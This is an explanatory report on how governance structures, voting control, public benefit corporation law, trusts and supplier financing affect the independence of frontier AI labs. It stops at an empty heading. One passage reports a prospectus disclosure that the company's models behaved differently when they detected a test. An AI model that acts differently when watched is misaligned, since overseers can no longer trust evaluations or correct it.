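# How leadership and governance structures affect the independence and survival of frontier AI labs

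## Who controls an AI company, and what independence and survival mean

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX each run a lab inside a larger business. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are two of the best-known labs outside the United States. Few young companies have ever spent money nearly as fast as these labs do, and some of the labs have committed in their founding documents to a public purpose as well as profit. People disagree about what determines whether a lab keeps that commitment and continues to make its own decisions. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who holds which powers over a company.

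### What each party can do

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business.

The board of directors has the legal authority to direct the company. It can dismiss the chief executive, turn down a merger or stop a product without a shareholder vote. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. In an ordinary company, they serve the company itself and its shareholders.

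Shareholders have limited direct power over a company. They can replace directors and approve or reject a few large changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document), but they cannot order the board to release or shelve a model. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the board normally has to propose such changes before shareholders can vote on them.

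The chief executive hires staff, sets budgets and signs contracts, and keeps the job only as long as the board allows. But the chief executive also makes many of a lab's important decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety committee of the nonprofit above the company can still halt a release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in the company's prospectus leaving such a decision to the board.

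A parent company holds all or most of the votes in another company, its subsidiary. It can replace the subsidiary's directors at any time, so the subsidiary's board has little power to resist it. A lab that is only a division of the parent has no board of its own. The parent's management appoints the lab's head, sets its budget and can merge it with another team.

### Owning shares and holding votes

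A share combines a claim on the company's money (dividends, or part of the price if someone buys the company) with a vote, but lawyers can separate the two. A supervoting share has far more votes than an ordinary share with the same economic claim, often ten instead of one.

Before SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those percentages imply about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares, so he held about half of the stock. Critics of the arrangement gave lower figures, 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported. They also noted that only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he cannot be removed from either post without his own votes.

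A share can also carry votes without any economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, describes a single share that gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints all of the business's directors and can remove any of them. Ownership percentages, which news reports quote most often, can therefore be a poor guide to who controls a company.

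A company is under founder control when its founders hold enough votes to decide most shareholder questions, whatever the other owners want. Mark Zuckerberg has this control at Meta, where he holds more than half of the votes but less than 15% of the shares.

### The legal forms that labs use

A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and even control a business, but it cannot distribute profits to anyone, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. In the United States, the state attorney general usually enforces these rules, since there are no shareholders to object.

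A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and seeks profit, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial returns against a public purpose written into the charter and the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a PBC, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a PBC. The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors have a great deal of discretion. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors use that discretion, which leaves users and the general public unable to do so.

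A purpose trust holds property to serve a goal. Unlike most private trusts, it has no beneficiaries who could collect the proceeds. The main example among the labs is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Their shares let them choose those directors but carry no economic rights.

Each of these can form part of a mission-protecting structure, meaning any legal arrangement intended to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose. Supervoting shares can also protect that purpose if their holder believes in it, but they give the same control to a holder who does not.

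"Controlled company" is a narrower term from stock exchange rules. On Nasdaq, it means a listed company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company may opt out of certain safeguards for small shareholders, including the rule that most directors must be independent of management. Anthropic and SpaceX both have this status. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intended to use the exemptions.

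### Why the money matters so much

An ordinary software startup spends mostly on salaries, can start selling early, and each new customer costs it little. A frontier lab has to pay for compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models) before it has a product, and again every time someone uses the product. It must also start on the next model before the last one has earned back its cost, because rivals are doing so.

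In November 2026, investors paid about $119.5 billion for Anthropic shares in its stock market listing and a private sale alongside it (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly all of that went to the company, which will need the cash. It will probably burn through billions of dollars in its first years as a listed business, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

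Whoever supplies money on this scale may want something in return, such as votes, a board seat, a contractual veto or a promise to buy the supplier's chips. How much a lab must concede depends a good deal on its valuation, and a lab can raise a large sum while giving up little for as long as investors value it highly. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the shares it sold amounted to roughly 8% of the company. Mistral's latest funding round raised €3 billion at a valuation a little above €21 billion, which works out at about 14%.

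### Three kinds of independence, three kinds of survival

In this report, a lab is independent if it can make its main decisions without the consent of an investor, a parent company or a government. Those decisions include what to train, what to release, who runs the lab and whether to sell it. An independent lab can still be influenced by others, such as large customers, as long as it does not need their permission.

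A lab's independence from investors depends on contracts as well as votes. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to approve a sale or a new issue of shares. An investor with this right and 10% of the shares can block a deal that a 30% shareholder without it could not. A lab inside a larger company has no independence from its parent, though the parent's funding may mean it does not need to raise money from anyone else.

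Independence from the state must be defined more carefully, since every company has to obey the law. A lab loses this independence when officials can dictate decisions that the law otherwise leaves to the company, or can punish it for refusing. The US defense department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk raised this issue, and on August 27, 2026 a federal court in California ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Governments can also gain influence by buying shares. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, for example, invested in Mistral's latest funding round.

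Survival also has three meanings, and people arguing about whether a lab survived often switch between them. The organization may continue, with its staff and its work. It may stay a separate company. Or its stated purpose may still guide it. Musk's lab xAI survived in the first sense but not the second. SpaceX acquired it on February 2, 2026, and the lab continued as part of SpaceX, with Musk still in charge. Because he controlled both companies, the accountants treated the deal as one between entities under common control.

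Survival of purpose is the hardest of the three to judge, because a company can stop acting on its stated purpose without changing its charter. A lab's decisions when its purpose would cost it money are better evidence, but outsiders seldom see those decisions being made.

Suppose four researchers found Tern, a PBC whose charter commits it to AI for medical research. They keep 20 million shares with ten votes each, and investors pay $10 billion for 80 million shares with one vote each. The founders own a fifth of Tern but hold 200 million of its 280 million votes, about 71%. The investors have no vetoes, Tern has no parent company, and no government has a say in its plans, so it is independent in every sense. Three years later the founders decide that advertising would make more money, so they amend the charter and drop the medical work. Tern is still independent and survives as an organization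 and a separate company, but it no longer serves its original purpose.

If the founders instead sold Tern to a large drugmaker that funded it and left the researchers to their medical work, Tern would lose its independence from a parent and would no longer survive as a separate company. The organization and its purpose would both survive, but only for as long as the drugmaker wanted them to. If a government then demanded to approve each new model before release, Tern would also lose its independence from the state, even with no change in ownership.

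### Who controls which lab in December 2026

The table gives the position at the main labs. Its last column concerns funding beyond what a lab's own customers pay.

| Lab | Who picks the board | Who supplies most of the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director | Private investors, with Microsoft and SoftBank among the largest |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of seven directors; the founders' votes decide the other three | Private investors and, since November 2026, public shareholders; suppliers such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the investors |
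| Google DeepMind | The board that counts is that of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's shareholders elect it, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes | Alphabet, mainly from advertising |
| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes | Meta's own business, mainly advertising |
| xAI (within SpaceX) | Elon Musk, whose votes can elect the whole SpaceX board | SpaceX, from its revenue and from investors |
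| Mistral | Not stated in Mistral's or ASML's announcement of its last two funding rounds | Private investors; Samsung led the 2026 round and ASML the one before |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who holds an estimated 67% of the company | Chinese companies and funds, some of them state-backed; Tencent and the battery maker CATL put the most into the latest round |

Mistral's row is the least certain. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11% of the company. It also received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which gives it an advisory role but no vote on the board (ASML, 2025). The role of public money is also easy to misread. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the latest round, as the European Commission's, while Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology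 frontier* lists the private investment firm EQT as the fund's manager.

DeepSeek took in far more outside money in 2026, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave up little control. Its autumn round raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The investors hold their stake indirectly, as partners in a vehicle that owns 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. A firm that is 99% Liang's manages the vehicle, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). This arrangement gives the investors the economic benefit of the shares while Liang keeps control of them. It is unclear whether that control would protect him from a request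 by the Chinese government.

Money also moves between rivals. Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026 but said that it might stay private for longer, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*.

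There are four competing explanations for what happens to frontier AI labs. The first is their legal structure, the second is the ability of investors and staff to leave, and the third is the founders' control and political skill. The fourth is that competition between labs leaves them little choice, whatever their charters say. Five disputed questions help to test these explanations: whether a board can remove a founder in practice, as OpenAI's board tried to do in November 2023; whether a nonprofit can keep control of a company that needs billions of dollars; whether founder control protects a lab's purpose, now that Anthropic is a listed company; why some labs stay independent while larger companies absorb others; and whether a lab can refuse its own government.

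## The view that legal structure can hold a lab to its purpose

People who think legal structure can hold a lab to its purpose argue that founders make their promises while the company is small and the promises are easy to keep. Keeping them is harder years later, when delaying a release might cost billions of dollars and the investors, staff and founders all have fortunes at stake. Founders can prepare for this by settling early who will appoint the directors and what those directors may take into account. Outsiders who can read the arrangement then have a reason other than the leaders' character to trust the lab.

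Anthropic made a version of this argument when it introduced the LTBT in 2023. The general public would bear much of the harm if a powerful model went wrong, but unlike customers, workers and suppliers, it cannot bargain with the company over terms. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary corporation, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic expected profit and public benefit to usually align, and meant the trust for rare, extreme decisions, such as how carefully to check a model for catastrophic risks before release. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), described the goal as a legal design that could commit the company to safety and still let investors profit.

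### Why a firm might give up profit to gain trust

The law professor Henry Hansmann set out the theory behind this view in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that nonprofits exist in a market economy because some buyers cannot check what they are paying for. A donor who pays a charity to feed people in a distant famine will probably never see whether the food arrives. A family choosing a nursing home cannot see the care residents get at night. In such cases, an owner who can keep the savings has a reason to cut quality, and buyers know it. The people who run a nonprofit cannot pay its profits to themselves, so they have less to gain by cheating.

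The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this idea formally in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). To use invented numbers, suppose skimping on care saves a nursing home $100 per resident, but guilt and the risk to the manager's reputation feel like a $60 loss. The owner of a for-profit home keeps the $100 and comes out $40 ahead. The head of a nonprofit can spend the savings only on perks, such as a nicer office, that are worth perhaps $40 to them, and so comes out $20 behind. Families who understand this will pay more at the nonprofit, so even a fairly selfish founder may choose that form.

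Some evidence from nursing homes supports this view. Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing home quality in 2009. Every statistically significant comparison favored nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in only three. The rest had mixed results.

The safety of an AI model is at least as hard to check as work done on a night shift. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring misses some deployments, as Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) noted. So Hansmann's theory seems to fit, and OpenAI did begin as a nonprofit in 2015. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares, and Hansmann himself counted trouble raising capital among the form's weaknesses. A PBC can sell shares because it can pay profits to shareholders, but this removes the restriction that made a nonprofit's promise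 believable. A PBC's promise therefore depends on its directors' duty and on who can enforce it.

### What the directors of a Delaware PBC must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against other interests, but other parts of the same law make this duty hard to breach.

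A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, free of personal conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbor. A board that read the safety reports on a new model, argued about them and released it anyway would almost certainly be protected by it.

Directors who fail even that test are unlikely to pay damages themselves. A Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Failing to balance interests as required doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A successful plaintiff could usually hope for no more than a court order blocking or undoing the decision.

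The board must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the company's charter or bylaws require that.

Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty if they together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, shares with a market value of at least $2 million are also enough, even if they make up less than 2%.

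Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so $2 million was worth 24,097 shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two percent of the company would have been worth about $30 billion, far more than $2 million, so the $2 million test applies. Shareholders can therefore bring a case if they own, alone or together, about 1/750,000 of Anthropic. The number of shares they need depends on the market price on the day they file. At $40 a share, they would need 50,000.

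The stock market listing made Anthropic's purpose much easier to enforce in court, even though critics worry that it will weaken that purpose. OpenAI is still private, so only the 2% test applies to it. At its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% was $10 billion of stock. A few safety-minded investors could plausibly put together $2 million in Anthropic shares and sue. A hedge fund that thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety could do the same, since shareholders' returns are also part of the balance.

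Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the company's purpose, even when that purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, because directors owe no duty to people merely because they would benefit from it. Someone injured by a model may have a claim under other laws, such as those on defective products, but cannot ask a court to decide whether the board weighed the public's interests properly.

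### What PBC status might have changed at Twitter

The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what the form is for. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he imagines that Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square. In his view, they would still have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Musk's offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors agreed in April 2022 to sell for about $44 billion. When Musk tried to back out that July, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

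Delaware law gave the directors a little more room than this suggests. The strict rule, from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, requires a board to seek the best price reasonably available once it decides to sell control (Sidley, *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, 2026). A board that has not decided to sell can sometimes reject a high bid because it believes the company will be worth more on its own. In 2011 a Delaware court let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, do that. But Twitter's directors would have needed a reason connected to shareholders' wealth, and distrust of the buyer's politics or judgment is hard to present as one.

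If Twitter had been a PBC with a charter commitment to open public debate, for example, its directors could have given that distrust as their reason for turning Musk down or accepting a lower offer from someone they trusted. But they could also have balanced the same interests, decided that $44 billion was worth the risk to public debate, and sold to Musk anyway.

A Delaware court confirmed this freedom in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running short of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in new financing and converted their debt into shares, which raised their stake from about 25% to nearly 85% (*Delaware Chancery*, 2026). Other shareholders sued. The court dismissed the case because they had not alleged enough to overcome the safe harbor, and it held that PBC directors have no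 duty to get the highest price when they sell control (Morrison Foerster, *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors*, 2026). It left open whether judges should examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions. According to Reed Smith, the court suggested a standard called "PBC enhanced scrutiny" but did not say what it would involve.

This gives a lab real protection against a wealthy hostile bidder, because the board can refuse to sell on grounds of purpose without much fear of losing in court. But the directors of MPower used the same freedom to hand control to two creditors. A lab's directors could do the same in a cash crisis if they were informed and had no conflicts of interest.

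### Permission to serve a purpose, and a reason to

Critics of the PBC form therefore object that it lets directors weigh a purpose without requiring them to serve it. Vague wording adds to the problem. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to develop AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement," and later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit, according to charter documents that Willison (2026) found. A board could cite either phrase to justify holding back a risky model or releasing it before a less careful rival released something worse.

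A company can also give up its benefit-corporation status. Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has needed only its board's proposal and the approval of a majority of its shares to do so, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. The public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported it.

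Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI, which has changed its form repeatedly, and with Anthropic. She argues that all three end up resolving conflicts between purpose and profit in favor of profit. This resembles what economists call "amoral drift," a term the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies to OpenAI.

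Lévesque's claim has at least one apparent exception. Gadinis pointed out that, according to the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, and gave up substantial revenue by doing so. If that account is right, the claim is too sweeping. But the episode does little to prove that legal structure works, because the founders who chose Anthropic's structure were still running the company and might have made the same decision in an ordinary corporation.

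Defenders of legal structure mostly accept that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form is not enough on its own. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. Defenders argue that a lab also needs a separate body with the power to appoint and remove directors. PBC law allows directors to put the purpose first, and the need to satisfy this body to keep their seats gives them a reason to do so. On this view, founders should give that power to people who will not get rich from the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both follow this logic.

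I would expect this reply to matter more than anything in the PBC statute.

This view depends on whether guardians with no financial stake use their power, and use it for the stated purpose. Companies outside AI have tried several versions of this structure.

### Advisers without power, and guardians with some

The weakest version is an advisory ethics board, which lets a company hear outside judgment without having to follow it. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees and others protested against one of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had a more serious board, and in 2022 most of its members voted against a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve members resigned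 and Axon paused the project, but advisers can use resignation to embarrass a company only once.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board of guardians with legal powers. The board chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling there. According to Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and co-authors use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will hurt investors and also defeat their own aim. The case also shows the risk of giving guardians only partial power, because the board had a say over the mission while Unilever still owned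 the business and could sell parts of it.

### The record of foundation-owned companies

The best evidence for strong guardians comes from Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control some of the country's largest companies, including Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, because nobody at the top gets rich when profits rise and no outsider can buy the company and replace its managers.

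Foundation-owned companies seem to do fine. A 2004 study by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange had accounting returns, stock returns and market values no worse than those of other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three co-authors, found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Advocates of this kind of ownership often cite Thomsen's research for the figure that such companies are about six times as likely as other companies to survive for half a century.

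That figure probably overstates what the foundations achieve. A founder usually sets up a foundation after the company has succeeded, so the comparison leaves out many firms that failed young. Many companies also disappear from the records because someone buys them, which a foundation can prevent by refusing to sell. The studies are therefore much better evidence about whether a company survives as a separate firm than about whether its stated purpose still guides it.

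How a foundation is set up also seems to matter. Hansmann and Thomsen compared about a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). Companies earned higher returns when their foundations kept more distance from them, for example by having fewer people sit on both boards.

Novo Nordisk's foundation showed in 2025 that a foundation can use its power decisively, though it intervened over business performance. After the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to its board. The chairman and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company.

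Frontier labs differ from these companies in ways that weaken the comparison. A mature drugmaker can pay for its growth out of profits, while a lab that sells new shares every year or so dilutes its guardian's voting power unless the guardian has special voting rights. A Danish foundation needs a public authority's approval to change its charter, whereas the LTBT's original terms, according to Morley and colleagues, left enforcement to the company and to long-standing groups of its shareholders.

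The guardians' tasks differ too. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund science and humanitarian work, and higher profits help with both. A lab's guardians may have to stop a profitable product while the lab needs the money to train its next model. The Danish studies provide little evidence about whether guardians would do that.

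## The view that investors and staff hold the real power

People who think investors and staff hold the real power argue that control of a lab ends up with whoever can withhold the money, compute or skilled people it cannot do without. If a board stopped a profitable model, engineers could resign the next day, investors could skip the next funding round, and the company that rents the lab its chips could favor a rival when it next had spare capacity. They expect a board to foresee this and give way before anyone makes a threat.

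People who hold this view mainly cite OpenAI. In November 2023 its board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its server access, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

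### How a market in companies rewards profit

The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Hart and Zingales (2017), who asked in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* why a company might pursue only profit when most of its owners also care about other things.

In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage some weight, λ, between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for their own money). A shareholder will vote for the clean option if 100 is greater than 150 − 60λ, or in other words if λ is above 5/6. If every shareholder's λ is above 5/6 and the company holds a vote, it will choose the clean option.

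A takeover bid can get around the vote. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and announces that, if he wins a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder's decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and focus on the price. Selling gets them $120 for something worth $100 if the bid fails, and $120 instead of $110 if it succeeds. So everyone sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty option and makes $30. Nobody has a reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because a conscientious buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would then earn $100. Directors who want to avoid a takeover therefore have a reason to choose the dirty option themselves.

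Hart and Zingales thought this pressure had already weakened in the United States. Delaware courts had made offers with two such different prices very difficult, and the "poison pill," which lets a board dilute a hostile bidder's stake, in effect forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote. They expected some drift to continue because many directors believe the law requires them to maximize the share price, a belief the economists considered mistaken. Directors of a PBC cannot claim that the law requires this of them.

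Hostile bids also explain little of what happens at the leading labs. A group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI in February 2025, and OpenAI refused. The Harvard Law Review article keeps the idea of drift but attributes it to employees and suppliers, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when these groups posed the greater danger.

Startups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce talent and compute, so they pay partly in shares. A salaried engineer or a supplier owed money mostly wants the company to stay solvent, but one with a large stake would gain far more if a risky bet succeeded. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these engineers and suppliers can also bring the company to a halt by leaving. The article calls them "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both labs toward profit regardless of their charters. It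 describes its account of OpenAI's 2023 crisis as partly speculative.

### Tallarita on the limits of a board

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, first applied amoral drift to AI companies in the Harvard Business Review, a few weeks after Altman's return. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita observed that hiring Altman and his colleagues would in effect have let Microsoft buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's charter does not bind its employees, who can take their knowledge to a firm with no such charter. Larger companies have since done something similar through license-and-hire deals.

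Tallarita also doubted that investors would fund a structure that worked. A lab that firmly ruled out putting profit first would raise less money than one with vaguer rules, so the people drafting the rules have a reason to leave a way out. Anthropic's lawyers included a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors fire the company's guardians, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

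Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarized his advice to boards, which began with limiting the power of executives as well as investors. He warned that independent directors do not necessarily work hard for a social goal and may need outside scrutiny or a reward for pursuing it. He also wanted directors whose view of the risks differed from that of the developers. The board that fired Altman may have had too many AI experts to provide that difference, and the businesspeople who replaced them may have been no better. Because the right to shut down an AI system is worthless if nobody can do so, he expected that governments would have to deal with catastrophic risks.

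Some of the Danish foundations have kept control of large companies for generations, which partly counters Tallarita's argument, but they haven't constantly needed new investors as a lab does.

### How fast founders' stakes shrink

Suppose a lab's founders own the whole company, and in each funding round the lab sells investors new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company. Each round leaves the founders with 80% of their previous stake, so they own 80% of the company after one round, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four. If every share has one vote, they lose their majority in the fourth round, or sooner if staff also receive shares.

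The leading labs have recently sold much less than 20% of their equity per funding round. AllMind lists a $13 billion Anthropic round in September 2025 at a $183 billion valuation, and a $30 billion round in February 2026 at $380 billion. The new investors received about 7% and 8% of the company. If each round sold 8%, founders who started with all the shares would still own a majority after eight rounds.

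Founders give up far more ownership for each dollar they raise early. Amazon lent Anthropic billions of dollars in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The public paid $83 a share in the listing, so a dollar lent at the lower of Amazon's prices bought about 40 times as many shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued the notes' claim on 1.84 billion shares at about $152.8 billion.

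A special voting share, like the one Anthropic's co-founders hold, can protect founders from losing votes through dilution. But dilution still gives other people more of the gains from growth, including some who supply things the lab needs.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a maker of chips and other data center equipment, all supply, help finance and partly own Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News. Together, the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, also bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering.

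These shares give the suppliers very little formal power. Anthropic mainly gives its business partners Class N stock, which has no vote unless the law requires one and generally becomes ordinary voting stock only when the partner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Any influence the suppliers have is more likely to come from their other contracts.

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt, and Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon offers credit that becomes available as it delivers compute. Google also agreed to provide financing, with $10 billion still available after the listing, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic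 After the IPO*.

Google can make its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Of the terms in the filings, this one comes closest to the pressure that the Harvard Law Review article describes. A lab that needs to reach a revenue target has a reason to release a model sooner, even though Google has no vote on the release. No public evidence shows that the targets have changed a release decision.

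Anthropic has also promised large sums to its suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) found commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion in the October prospectus, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Fortune reported in November that the prospectus version from that month disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts.

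*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, although payment falls due only as they deliver it. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The total of about $276 billion is more than twice the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its listing and the private sale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

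Fixed bills make it harder for a lab to afford a safety delay. According to Forlini, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If a delay had cost it half of that revenue, it could have paid for the compute but would have had almost nothing left for salaries. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of it in the first half of 2026.

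OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by the end of 2023, much of it apparently in cloud computing credits. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the for-profit company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia chips. Nvidia's share of the funding round OpenAI announced in February 2026 was $30 billion.

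In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained various rights to be consulted, to share in revenue and to restrict some of the labs' dealings with others. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors also saw confidential technical and business information. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers and for other developers to get compute, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

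Anthropic's prospectus raises some of the same concerns. It warns that the company's suppliers compete with it, could put their own compute needs first, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete.

### Whether several backers are safer than one

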